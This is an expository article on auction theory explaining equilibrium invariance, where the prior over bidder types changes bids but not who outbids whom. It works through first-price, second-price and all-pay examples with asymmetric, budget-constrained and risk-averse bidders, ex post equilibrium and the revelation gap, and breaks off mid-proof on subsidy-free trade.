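# Equilibrium invariance in auctions: when the prior over types does not change who beats whom

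## Why does a bidder's best bid depend on the prior?

An auction uses bids to decide who wins an object or a contract and at what price. Auction theory studies how people should bid under a given set of rules and what the seller or buyer can expect as a result. Under most rules, a bidder's best bid depends on what the bidder believes about the competition. In some auctions, the same kind of bidder beats the same kind of rival whatever those beliefs are, even if both of their bids change. This property is called equilibrium invariance. Feffer (2024) defined it in *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* for auctions in which firms compete for a contract on both price and quality. Feffer calls it the "fixed-order property" in the revised paper, *Belief Precision and Simplicity in Scoring Auctions*.

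Three auction formats illustrate the problem. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bid also wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an all-pay auction, the highest bid wins and everyone pays their own bid, including the losers, much as every grant applicant puts effort into applying. Companies and governments commonly use first-price auctions to buy goods and services and award public contracts, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics. Second-price auctions are less common.

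### Values, types and the prior

This section assumes that bidders have private values, which is the simplest assumption about what they know. Each bidder knows what the object is worth to them and would not revise that figure after learning what it is worth to someone else. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. Drilling rights are different, because a company could learn something about how much oil is there from another company's geological tests.

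A bidder's type is the bidder's private information, which in the auctions here is a single number, the bidder's value. The term comes from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. What I should bid depends on what I think your value is, but also on what I think you think my value is, since that affects your bid, and so on without end. Harsanyi stopped this regress by imagining a lottery before the game starts, which draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then sees only their own type. Players can work out what the others must believe, because they all start from the same distribution and differ only in which type they have seen.

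That distribution is the prior. Most of auction theory assumes that all bidders hold the same prior, which is called the common prior assumption. William Vickrey used it six years before Harsanyi, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). He compared an auction to a parlour game in which each player draws a card from a deck of known composition, reads a value from it, and bids without showing the card.

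A strategy is a rule that turns a type into a bid. Strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when each type's bid is best given the prior and the other bidders' strategies.

### Working out the first-price bid

Suppose a bidder values the object at 0.6 and faces one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and who bids half that value. A bid of 0.2 wins 40% of the time at a profit of 0.4, for an average profit of 0.16. A bid of 0.4 wins 80% of the time at a profit of 0.2, which also averages 0.16. The best bid is 0.3, which wins 60% of the time at a profit of 0.3 and averages 0.18. Bidding the full 0.6 would always win but earn nothing. Bidding below one's break-even bid to profit from winning is called shading, and this bidder shades by half.

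But why would the rival bid half? The answer requires solving for both bidders at once. Suppose both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit, and that their values come independently from the same distribution on [0, 1]. Write F(v) for the probability that a value is at most v, and f(v) for the density. Suppose also that both follow the same increasing bid function b, with b(0) = 0. Choosing a bid then amounts to choosing a value z to imitate and bidding b(z). That bid wins when the rival's value is below z, so a bidder with value v expects to earn

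F(z) · (v − b(z)).

Raising z slightly has two effects. It adds wins at a rate f(z), each worth v − b(z), and it raises the price by b′(z) in the cases the bidder would have won anyway, which have probability F(z). At the best z these effects cancel. In equilibrium the best z must be v itself, since otherwise the bidder would want to depart from b. So

f(v) · (v − b(v)) = F(v) · b′(v).

Moving both terms in b to one side gives F(v)b′(v) + f(v)b(v) = v f(v), and the left-hand side is the derivative of F(v)b(v). Integrating from 0 to v and dividing by F(v) gives

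b(v) = (∫₀ᵛ x f(x) dx) / F(v) = E[x | x ≤ v].

A bidder's best bid is the average of the rival's value over the cases in which that value is below the bidder's own. Feffer uses the same formula. When both bidders follow it, a bidder with value v cannot gain by bidding as if their value were some other z, however far from v, because the slope of expected profit in z is f(z)(v − z), which is positive below v and negative above it.

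If values are uniform on [0, 1], rival values below 0.6 average 0.3, so a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.30, consistent with the equilibrium strategy of bidding half one's value. Now let F(v) = v², so that high values are more likely. The density is 2x, the integral of x · 2x from 0 to v is 2v³/3, and dividing by v² gives b(v) = 2v/3. The same bidder now bids 0.40 for the same object, because the rival comes from a different population.

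In the second-price auction, the bidder bids its value, 0.6, under both priors. Bidding 0.5 instead would change the outcome only when the rival bids between 0.5 and 0.6, and the bidder would then miss a profitable win. Bidding 0.7 would change the outcome only when the rival bids between 0.6 and 0.7, and the bidder would then win at a loss. This reasoning does not depend on F or on any assumption about how the rival chooses bids, so economists call truthful bidding a dominant strategy here. Vickrey counted this among the format's main advantages because it makes appraising the rest of the market "entirely superfluous".

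The prior still affects what the second-price bidder pays. When a bidder with value 0.6 wins, the price is the rival's value, which averages 0.30 under the uniform prior and 0.40 under F(v) = v². The same bidder would bid exactly these amounts in a first-price auction. This is an instance of what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the revenue-equivalence theorem, Vickrey's finding that the standard formats bring in the same expected revenue when bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral. Second-price rules adjust the price to the competition automatically, so only a first-price bidder has to make that adjustment in advance, using beliefs about the rival's value.

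The derivation is similar for the all-pay auction, except that the bidder pays b(z) whether or not the bid wins. Expected profit is therefore vF(z) − b(z), and the equilibrium bid is b(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x f(x) dx.

| Bid of a bidder with value 0.6 | Uniform prior | F(v) = v² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-price | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Second-price | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All-pay | 0.18 | 0.144 |

The same change of prior raises this bidder's first-price bid and lowers the all-pay bid. The chance of having the higher value falls from 60% to 36%, and in an all-pay auction the bidder pays without winning in the other 64% of cases. So stronger competition can raise or lower the best bid, depending on the auction format.

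Fiercer competition does not always raise a first-price bid, because the formula involves only values below the bidder's own. Suppose 90% of rivals have values above 0.6 and the other 10% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Competition is much fiercer than in either earlier example, yet a bidder with value 0.6 again bids 0.30, because the rival values below 0.6 still average 0.3. A first-price bidder therefore needs to know how the values below their own are distributed, and a rough impression of the market may not provide that. The bid also depends on the number of rivals. With N bidders and uniform values, Vickrey found that the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value, so a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.48 against four rivals.

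The same logic applies in reverse to procurement, where the lowest price wins, a seller's type is a cost, and shading means asking for more than the cost. When two sellers compete on price alone in a first-price auction, each bids the average of the rival's cost over the cases where it is higher than their own. A seller with cost 0.4 who believes costs are uniform on [0, 1] bids 0.70.

### Where a common prior could come from

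A bidder needs F to use the formula, but the rules of a real auction do not include it. One reply is that bidders don't need F itself. As Vickrey pointed out, only the probability distribution of the other bids directly concerns a bidder, and someone who watches enough rounds of the same game can learn that from experience. This seems a fair description of some markets, such as the Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands. The price there falls until a buyer accepts it, a format strategically equivalent to the first-price auction. Aalsmeer sells around 20 million flowers a day, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, so a regular buyer has plenty of data.

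Feffer argues that large government contracts come up too rarely for bidders' beliefs to converge through experience, and notes that firms often hire market researchers and auction consultants to help them bid. Those firms are buying information about the prior, and two firms with different consultants have no particular reason to arrive at the same prior. A bidder with the wrong prior may also lose money as a result.

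Whether bidders learn the prior depends on what they observe after each auction as well as on how often they bid. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1996) studies players who face the same game repeatedly, with new types drawn each time from a fixed distribution, and who learn from what they observe after each round. The only stable outcomes are equilibria with a common prior if players see everyone's actions and types, but mistaken beliefs can persist if they see less. A firm that learns only that it lost a tender has little information with which to correct its beliefs, and its old observations become even less useful if the industry changes between contracts.

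The same analysis also raises a problem for the obvious fix of giving each bidder a different prior and keeping the rest of the theory. Equilibrium requires bidders to be right about each other's strategies. Dekel and colleagues argue that players who observe enough to learn their opponents' strategies would tend to learn the distribution of types as well, so only very special assumptions would let them agree about the strategies and still disagree about the prior. They accept that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, but they object to dropping that assumption while still using ordinary equilibrium unchanged.

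Economists have also questioned the common prior assumption on principle. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asked why economists accept that preferences differ from person to person but resist treating probabilities the same way. Harsanyi did extend the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit a single distribution, though most of his 1967 paper assumes that they do. Allouah and Besbes raise a practical objection in *Prior-Independent Optimal Auctions* (2020). They state that a common prior is not available and that it is unclear how the seller's and buyers' beliefs would come to coincide or be correct.

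Robert Wilson's *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987) is the best-known statement of the general worry. Wilson accepted treating the rules of trade as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. But he objected to treating other things that way, such as one agent's probability assessment of another's preferences, which is what a prior over types is. He thought progress would depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" required for useful analysis.

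This became known as the Wilson doctrine. Auction designers usually read it more narrowly, as a demand that their rules work without anyone knowing details such as the distribution of values. Wilson agreed with the spirit of that demand but was surprised to get the credit for it. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris took up the broader complaint that the theory of designing such rules assumes too much common knowledge among the players and the planner.

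The doctrine doesn't specify what should stop depending on the prior. It could be the bids, as in the second-price auction, or only the ranking of the bidders. In the first-price example, both bids change with the prior, but the bidder with value 0.6 still outbids the bidder with value 0.5, by 0.30 to 0.25 under one prior and 0.40 to 0.33 under the other.

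## What stays the same when an equilibrium is invariant?

Equilibrium invariance fixes the order of the bids, and therefore who wins, but the bids themselves can change with the prior. A stronger property, prior-free bids, requires every type to make the same equilibrium bid under every prior, as in the second-price auction.

### The definition

Feffer defines the property in two steps. Let θ stand for a type and g for the density of the prior, and write s*(θ, g) for what type θ bids in equilibrium when the prior is g. In Feffer's procurement auctions, s* is the score that the buyer's formula gives to an offer of price and quality. In an ordinary auction it is just the bid. The first step ranks types under a single prior:

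θ₁ ranks at least as high as θ₂ at g if and only if s*(θ₁, g) ≥ s*(θ₂, g).

The second step compares priors. Equilibrium invariance holds if, for all types θ₁ and θ₂ and all priors g₁ and g₂,

θ₁ ranks at least as high as θ₂ at g₁ if and only if it does so at g₂.

In the revised paper's abstract, Feffer describes what stays fixed as the "ex post allocation ranking of types". "Ex post" means that the two types are given, so the ranking determines which one gets the contract if they meet. A type's overall chance of winning does change with the prior, because it averages over all the rivals the type might meet.

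Because the condition runs in both directions, two types that bid the same under one prior must bid the same under all of them. It applies only to priors with a strictly positive density, meaning that every region of possible types has some chance of occurring. Without this restriction, even the ordinary first-price auction would fail the condition. Suppose that no rival ever has a value between 0.5 and 0.6. A first-price bidder with value 0.6 then has no reason to bid more than a bidder with value 0.5, since there is nobody in between to beat, and both bid the average of the rival values below 0.5. Feffer also assumes conditions that give each prior exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all bidders use the same strategy. With several equilibria, a single prior could produce several rankings.

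The definition does not require the ranking to be a good one. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) gives the simple example of a mechanism that assigns a good at random to one of two agents, who have no choices to make. Every type ties with every other type whatever the prior, so the ranking is fixed but does not help identify the agent who values the good more.

### Fixed bids and fixed order

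Prior-free bids imply equilibrium invariance. If s*(θ, g) does not depend on g, then neither does the comparison between s*(θ₁, g) and s*(θ₂, g).

The converse is false, and the symmetric first-price auction is enough to refute it. Rearranging the equilibrium condition from the previous section gives the slope of the bid function:

b′(v) = f(v) · (v − b(v)) / F(v).

For any v above zero, the bid b(v) is an average of values below v, so v − b(v) is positive. The density f(v) is positive by assumption. The slope of b is therefore positive under every prior that the definition allows, and the bidder with the higher value always bids more. The amounts bid still change with the prior.

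The all-pay auction also keeps its ranking. Its equilibrium bid is v²/2 under the uniform prior and 2v³/3 under F(v) = v², so moving from the first prior to the second lowers the bid of every type below 0.75 and raises the bid of every type above it. The ranking stays the same because the slope of the bid function is v·f(v), which is positive under any allowed prior. Feffer explains more generally that when types are single numbers, they have a natural order, and equilibrium bids in first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions increase with type whatever the prior.

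Suppose bidders report their values to a machine, which then submits their equilibrium bids for them. In a second-price auction, the same machine works for every prior. In a first-price auction, the machine must bid half the reported value under the uniform prior and two thirds of it under F(v) = v². Feffer and Tokarski make this point about direct mechanisms in general, noting that the rules of a first-price auction treat a given bid the same way whatever the prior, but the equilibrium bid for a reported type generally varies with the prior. Equilibrium invariance means that the same reports always produce the same winner, and only the price depends on the prior.

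### Bidders from different populations

So far, both bidders have drawn their values from the same distribution. But in many auctions, everyone knows that one bidder is likely to value the object more than another, as when an established firm bids against a new entrant for a licence. The prior is then a pair of distributions, and a type has to include the bidder's identity as well as a value. Feffer's definition assumes a common distribution, so it has to be extended to cover this case, and the first-price auction does not satisfy the extended definition.

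Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, solve a case that shows why. A weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1/(1 + z), and a strong bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1/(1 − z). Take z = 1/3, so that the ranges end at 0.75 and 1.5. Suppose that both begin by bidding half their value, which would be an equilibrium if z were zero. A strong bidder with value 1.5 would bid 0.75, while the weak bidder would never bid more than 0.375. The strong bidder could cut that bid by half and still win every time, so strong bidders shade more. Their bids now lie closer together, which means that a small increase in the weak bidder's bid overtakes more of them than before. The weak bidder responds by shading less. In the equilibrium that results, a bid of b comes from

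- a strong bidder with value 2b / (1 − z(2b)²), or
- a weak bidder with value 2b / (1 + z(2b)²).

A weak bidder with value 0.6 therefore bids about 0.35, and a strong bidder with value 0.65 bids about 0.29, so the weak bidder wins. If both values came from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], these bidders would bid 0.30 and 0.325, and the bidder with value 0.65 would win.

Kirkegaard (2011), in *Ranking Asymmetric Auctions using the Dispersive Order*, limits how far a weak bidder can outbid strong rivals with higher values, under a standard condition on the two distributions. Roughly, given that a bidder's value is below some ceiling, a strong bidder's value must be at least as likely as a weak bidder's to lie close to that ceiling. A weak bidder with any chance of winning then bids the same as a strong bidder whose value is at least as high but whose percentile in their own distribution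 is no higher. In the example, a weak bidder with value 0.6 is at the 80th percentile and bids the same as a strong bidder with value about 0.83, which is below the strong bidder's 80th percentile of 1.2. This weak bidder therefore beats every strong rival with a value between 0.6 and about 0.83. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, so the higher value wins under any pair of distributions.

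Even when bidders are asymmetric, the one with the higher value may always win. Maskin and Riley also consider a strong bidder whose value is uniform between 2 and 3, facing a weak bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The strong bidder would lose so much by being outbid that its best choice is to bid 1 and win for certain.

The reversals don't come from biased rules either. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions are all anonymous, meaning that they ignore who made which bid, but Deb and Pai (2013) observe in *Symmetric Auctions* that bidders from different distributions may still follow different strategies. Their main result is that anonymous rules can achieve a wide range of discriminatory outcomes, including the one that maximises the seller's expected revenue. That outcome ranks bidders by their virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F and f describe the bidder's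 own distribution. For a value that is uniform between 0 and a, this is 2v − a. The weak bidder with value 0.6 would then beat strong rivals with values up to 0.975, so this ranking favours the weak bidder more than the first-price auction does. Here the ranking depends on the prior by design, because the seller uses the distributions to write the payment rule.

### Bidders with limited budgets

Budgets can change the ranking even when all bidders come from the same population. A type then consists of a value and a budget, which is the most the bidder can pay. Kotowski (2020), in *First-price auctions with budget constraints*, calls the simplest equilibria of the first-price auction canonical. In these equilibria, each bidder bids either their budget or what an unconstrained bidder with the same value would bid, whichever is lower.

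Suppose bidders with tight budgets are so rare that nobody else adjusts to them. Bidder A has a value of 1 and a budget of 0.4. Bidder B has a value of 0.7 and no budget limit. Under uniform values, unconstrained bidders bid half their value, so B bids 0.35. A would like to bid 0.5 but can only bid 0.4, which is enough to win. Under F(v) = v³, unconstrained bidders bid three quarters of their value, so B bids 0.525. A would like to bid 0.75 but can still only bid 0.4, and loses.

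| Auction and prior | A's bid | B's bid | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price, uniform values | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| First-price, F(v) = v³ | 0.40 | 0.525 | B |
| Second-price, either prior | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

Tougher competition makes B shade its bid less, but A has no money left to raise its own. If F(v) = vᵏ, unconstrained bidders bid k/(k + 1) of their value, and B outbids A once k exceeds 4/3. Adding a third bidder has the same effect. With three bidders and uniform values, the unconstrained bid is two thirds of the value, so B bids about 0.47 and beats A.

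In the second-price auction, A does best to bid the whole budget of 0.4. A cannot bid more, and bidding less would give up some profitable wins at prices below 0.4. B bids 0.7. Neither bid depends on the prior, so changing the prior does not change the ranking.

The ranking is fixed in favour of the bidder who wants the object less, though, and this problem is more general. *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) finds that first-price auctions yield higher expected revenue and higher social surplus than second-price auctions when bidders face absolute spending limits. The example suggests one reason, which is that first-price bidders shade their bids, so a budget of 0.4 is less of a handicap when others bid half their value than when they bid all of it. With budgets, the format that keeps its ranking when the prior changes can therefore allocate the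 object worse on average.

The example assumed that tight budgets are rare, and the ranking can also change when they become common. Kotowski studies two bidders with uniform values, each of whom has a budget of either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. Bidding half one's value, up to the budget, is no longer an equilibrium. A bidder with the larger budget and a value just under 0.5 would bid just under 1/4. Raising that bid to slightly above 1/4 would beat every rival with the smaller budget and increase the chance of winning from about one half to more than three quarters, at almost no cost.

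In the actual equilibrium, a rich bidder's bid jumps from about 0.17 to 0.25 as their value passes 1/3. Above 1/3, the bid is (5 + 9v²)/(18 + 18v). A rich bidder with value 0.34 therefore narrowly beats a poor bidder with value 1, who can bid no more than 0.25. If poor bidders were very rare, that rich bidder would bid 0.17 and lose. The two cases differ only in the distribution of budgets. Kotowski also shows that budgets can produce several symmetric equilibria under one prior. The definition would then first need a rule for choosing among them.

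### Bidders with different attitudes to risk

A risk-averse bidder in a first-price auction gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, and so shades their bid less. If all bidders are equally risk-averse, they all shade less and the bidder with the highest value still wins. That bidder may lose, however, when some bidders are more risk-averse than others.

Suppose that a bidder's satisfaction with a profit of x is xʳ, where r = 1 means risk-neutral and a lower r means more risk-averse. As in the budget example, assume that risk-averse bidders are rare, so that the rival is almost certainly risk-neutral and bids k/(k + 1) of a value drawn from F(v) = vᵏ. The chance that a bid b wins is then proportional to bᵏ, up to the rival's highest possible bid. The bidder chooses b to maximise bᵏ(v − b)ʳ, which gives

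b = kv / (k + r).

The prior determines whether a risk-averse bidder with value 0.5 and r = 1/2 beats a risk-neutral bidder with value 0.6. Under uniform values (k = 1), the risk-averse bidder bids 0.33 and beats the other's 0.30. Under F(v) = v³, the risk-averse bidder bids 0.43 and loses to 0.45. Competition is stiffer under F(v) = v³, so even risk-neutral bidders shade little, and a risk-averse bidder has less shading to give up. Risk aversion raises this bidder's bid by a third under the uniform prior, which is enough to offset the rival's one-fifth higher value, but by only a seventh under F(v) = v³, which is too little to offset it.

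In a second-price auction, a bidder's attitude to risk doesn't affect which wins are profitable, so both bidders bid their values, and the bidder whose value is 0.6 wins under either prior.

There is some evidence that people differ in this way. In *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1988) extended the theory to such bidders and reported that the results of 47 experiments generally support their model, but not the version most theorists had used, which describes each bidder with a single parameter. The fit was still imperfect. The formula above makes bids proportional to values, so a line fitted to one person's bids should pass through zero, but for too many subjects it did not.

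### The comparison with irrelevant alternatives

Feffer relates equilibrium invariance to independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. The condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two, not on what they think of a third.

In an auction, types take the place of options, so when A meets B, the irrelevant alternatives are all the other types that either might have met instead. In the budget example, A and B each keep the same value and budget under both priors. The change of prior affects only how common other values are, but that is enough to reverse the first-price result. Feffer says that equilibrium invariance gives a concrete meaning to calling one type a "stronger bidder than" another. A first-price auction with budgets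 has no such ranking, because A beats B when high values are scarce and loses when they are common.

The comparison is only an analogy. In social choice, members' opinions of the two options stay fixed while their opinions of a third may change, whereas in an auction the two types stay fixed while beliefs about the rest of the population may change. The absent types matter only through those beliefs. If a third bidder turned up unexpectedly after A and B had sealed their bids, the order of those two bids would not change. But if A and B had expected that bidder, B would have bid 0.47 instead of 0.35, and A would have lost to B.

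## When can bids ignore the prior altogether, and what does that cost?

In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is best against every possible rival bid, so it is also best on average under every prior. With two bidders, if the same strategies form an equilibrium under every prior, each bid must be best not only on average but also once the bidder knows the rival's type.

Strategies form an ex post equilibrium if no bidder would want to change their bid after learning everyone's type, as long as the others follow their strategies. A dominant strategy has to be best whatever the others bid, including bids that no type would make in equilibrium.

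### From every prior to every rival

Take a bidder of type θ whose equilibrium bid is s(θ), and let b be any other bid. Write D(t) for how much more s(θ) earns than b when the rival has type t and bids s(t). Under a prior with density g, type θ is willing to bid s(θ) only if

∫ D(t) g(t) dt ≥ 0.

Suppose this holds for every strictly positive g, but D is negative at some rival type t₀. If D is continuous there, it lies below some negative number −ε throughout a small interval around t₀. Choose a prior that puts probability 1 − δ on that interval and spreads the remaining δ over all other types. If D never exceeds M, its average under this prior is at most −(1 − δ)ε + δM, which is negative when δ is small enough. Type θ would then prefer b, which contradicts the assumption. So D cannot be negative at t₀, and s(θ) is a best reply to that rival.

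A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires every type's bid to be a best response, however rare the type, so the proof holds even if type θ is very unlikely under the prior it uses.

The proof requires payoffs to be bounded and continuous in the rival's type. In auctions, continuity fails at ties, where a tiny change in the rival's type turns a win into a loss. A bid b that would tie with the rival is rarely a problem, because a slightly higher or lower bid does about as well without tying. The only rivals the proof doesn't cover are those who tie with s(θ) itself.

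The first-price auction fails this test. A bidder with value 0.6 would bid just over 0.1 if she knew that her rival would bid 0.1, and just over 0.25 if she knew that her rival would bid 0.25. No single bid is best against both, so no first-price strategy can be best under every prior.

*Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (Ledyard, 1978) is the usual source for the result that incentives which hold under every prior must hold in dominant strategies. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) proves this in a few lines for the case where the possible priors include those that put all their probability on one combination of types. The average payoff under such a prior is the payoff at that combination. Feffer's definition excludes such priors, but priors close to them are enough for the result.

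Suppose again that a machine submits the equilibrium bids for the types that bidders report, and that values are private. Whatever type t the rival reports, the machine bids s(t) for them, and s(θ) is type θ's best reply to that bid. Because values are private, whether the rival's report is honest doesn't affect type θ's payoff from these bids. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy in this direct mechanism (one in which bidders just report their types).

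In the original auction, the strategy may not be dominant, because a rival could make a bid that no type would make. Suppose that two bidders have values between 0 and 1 and that the seller adds a rule to a second-price auction. A bidder who bids more than 1 gets nothing, and the other bidder gets the object free, but only if they have bid zero. Bidding one's value is still an ex post equilibrium, since no type bids more than 1. It is not a dominant strategy, because if a rival bids 2, a bidder with a positive value does better by bidding zero.

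### More than two bidders

With three or more bidders, the proof has a gap if all draw their types independently from the same prior. A prior concentrated on one type gives all the rivals the same type, so it cannot isolate a case in which one rival is strong and another weak. *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) proves the equivalence for two bidders and notes that it does not generally hold for more.

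Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium under every common prior even when a bidder who knew the others' reports would misreport. Suppose A, B and C report their values in a second-price auction, and A also receives a bonus equal to A's report times the difference between B's report and C's. B's bonus is B's report times the difference between C's report and A's, and C's follows the same pattern. The bonuses always add up to zero, so they cost the seller nothing. Since B and C draw their values from the same distribution, the difference between their truthful reports averages zero, and so does A's bonus, whatever A reports. The bonuses therefore give A no reason to misreport under any common prior. But if A knew that B had reported 0.9 and C 0.2, each extra 0.1 in A's report would raise the bonus by 0.07, and A would overstate.

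Ordinary single-object auctions do not have this problem. Apart from ties, only the highest rival bid matters to a bidder in a first-price, second-price or all-pay auction, and a prior concentrated on type t₀ makes that bid s(t₀), however many rivals there are. The equivalence also holds if the strategies must work even when bidders have different type distributions, because a prior can then concentrate near any combination of types.

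### What the winner has to pay

Making truthful reporting a dominant strategy leaves the seller almost no freedom over prices. If losers pay nothing and, given the rivals' reports, a bidder wins with any report above some threshold τ and loses with any report below it, then the winner must pay τ, the lowest report that would still have won. Every winning report must carry the same price, or the bidder would always choose the cheapest one. If that price were below τ, a bidder whose value lay between the two would overstate it to win. If the price were above τ, a bidder whose value lay between the two would win at a loss by reporting truthfully, and would rather understate.

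The same result follows from the general formula for payments that Feng and Hartline take from Myerson (1981). With the rivals' reports fixed, let x(v) be the probability that a bidder who reports v wins. The payment is then

p(v) = v · x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt.

If x jumps from 0 to 1 at τ, a winner pays v − (v − τ) = τ. The formula also covers rules that assign the object by lottery.

This rules out the first-price auction, where a winner can pay less by bidding less, and the all-pay auction, where losers can too. A posted price meets the condition because the buyer cannot change it. Other formats require bidders to know only part of the prior, such as scoring auctions in which a bidder needs just two averages taken over it.

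The threshold can differ from the second-highest value. In the earlier example with a weak bidder (values up to 0.75) and a strong one (values up to 1.5), the seller's revenue-maximising rule ranks them by 2v − 0.75 and 2v − 1.5. A strong rival with value 0.9 scores 0.3. A weak bidder needs a value of 0.525 to match that score, and so pays 0.525 if she beats this rival. The seller needs the prior to choose this ranking, but once the ranking is public, bidders can report truthfully without knowing the prior.

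An auction with a fixed ranking can often be converted into one where bids don't depend on the prior. If types are single numbers and a higher type wins under every prior, the seller can ask bidders for their types, award the object to the highest, and charge the winner the lowest report that would still have won. This conversion turns a symmetric first-price or all-pay auction into a second-price auction. By revenue equivalence, risk-neutral bidders pay the same on average as before, so in this simplest setting removing the prior from the bids costs the seller no expected revenue.

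### When one bidder's information matters to another

With interdependent values, an ex post equilibrium need not be in dominant strategies. Suppose two firms have private estimates, t₁ and t₂, of how much oil a tract contains, and the tract is worth t₁ + t₂/2 to the first and t₂ + t₁/2 to the second. The firm that reports the higher estimate wins and pays a threshold price of 1.5 times the loser's report, which is what the tract would be worth to the winner if both estimates equaled that report.

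If t₁ = 0.6 and t₂ = 0.5, the first firm wins a tract worth 0.85 to it and pays 0.75. When both firms are honest, the one with the higher estimate always profits by the difference between the estimates, here t₁ − t₂, so neither firm needs a prior. Now suppose the second firm's true estimate is 0.2 but it reports 0.5. The first firm still pays 0.75, but the tract is worth only 0.7 to it, so it would have done better to lose. Honesty is therefore best only if the rival is also honest.

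The estimates here are single numbers, whereas Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame (2006), in *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation*, studied agents whose information has several dimensions and matters to other agents. They proved that, for almost all valuation functions, the only deterministic rules with an ex post equilibrium are those whose outcome does not depend on what the agents know.

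The threshold argument partly explains why. Suppose a group must choose between two sites for an airport. An agent's own report cannot change how much more that agent pays if the first site is chosen rather than the second, so the decision must switch exactly where the agent's gain from the first site equals that extra payment. If the agent's information has several dimensions, this condition determines how the rule must trade one piece of information against another along the boundary between the two choices. Each agent's condition applies to the same boundary, and the conditions agree only by coincidence.

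Auctions can be an exception to this result because a losing bidder typically doesn't care which rival wins, and "almost all" excludes valuations of that kind. For such cases, Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex Post Implementation in Environments with Private Goods*, constructed ex post equilibria even when information is multidimensional and values are interdependent. The negative result applies more directly to collective decisions, or to auctions where losers care who wins, for instance because the winner will compete with them afterwards.

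### Different rules for different beliefs

So far the rules and the strategies have stayed the same as the prior changed. Bergemann and Morris let the planner use different rules for different beliefs, as long as the outcomes are ones the planner wants. They asked whether an ex post equilibrium must exist if the planner can succeed under every possible description of what the agents might know and believe, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

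Suppose a planner can achieve a goal whatever agents believe about one another's types. "Robust Mechanism Design" (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) identifies two cases in which the planner can then also achieve it in an ex post equilibrium, where each agent's strategy would remain optimal even if they learned the others' types. In the first, the planner has exactly one desired outcome for each combination of types. In the second, each agent's payoff is value minus payment, and payments are unrestricted. The equivalence can fail when the planner accepts several outcomes, because the choice among them can then depend on beliefs. It also fails in some settings where payments must balance.

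Mechanisms with truthful dominant strategies generally fail to balance the central agency's budget, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet point out in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. They show that using individuals' beliefs can solve this problem when those beliefs meet a compatibility condition.

For example, if a buyer values a good at 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.3, they should trade. Under threshold payments, the buyer pays 0.3, the lowest value at which trade would still happen, and the seller receives 0.8, the highest cost at which it would. Somebody else has to supply the difference of 0.5.

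### Why the revelation principle doesn't help

Designers usually search for a good auction among direct mechanisms only. By the revelation principle, a designer can take any equilibrium of any mechanism and build the agents' strategies into the rules. The result is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes, in which truth-telling is an equilibrium. A designer who knows the prior therefore loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms.

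A designer who wants one set of rules for every prior cannot rely on replacing a mechanism with its truthful counterpart. As Feffer and Tokarski point out, a mechanism whose bids vary with the prior generally has no single truthful counterpart, so the designer would have to know the prior to choose the right one.

Feng and Hartline proposed measuring what a designer loses by insisting on truthful mechanisms when the agents know the prior but the designer doesn't. The benchmark is the best result that a designer who knew the prior could get under the same constraints. The first guarantee is the largest share of this benchmark that a single mechanism can achieve under every prior. The second is the largest share that a truthful mechanism can guarantee. The revelation gap, in the form that Hartline uses, is the fraction of the first guarantee lost by requiring truthfulness.

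| Setting | Best guarantee, truthful | Best guarantee, any mechanism | Revelation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade without subsidy | 0 | at least 0.50 | 1 |
| Welfare, common budget | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Revenue, one buyer and one sample | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

### Trade without a subsidy

In the trading problem, no truthful mechanism guarantees any positive share of the achievable gains. Hartline's proof uses priors that put all probability on one buyer value v and one seller cost c. To work under every such prior, a mechanism must make truth-telling a dominant strategy, never leave either side with a loss, and never run a deficit.

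Suppose that trade has probability at least ρ > 0 whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and that the probability is exactly ρ at some such pair (v, c). The buyer could claim a value just above c, trade with probability at least ρ, and pay barely more than c per unit of probability. Truth-telling must be at least as good, so the buyer must earn at least ρ(v − c). The same argument applies to the seller. Together they must earn at least 2ρ(v − c), but trade between them produces gains of only ρ(v − c).

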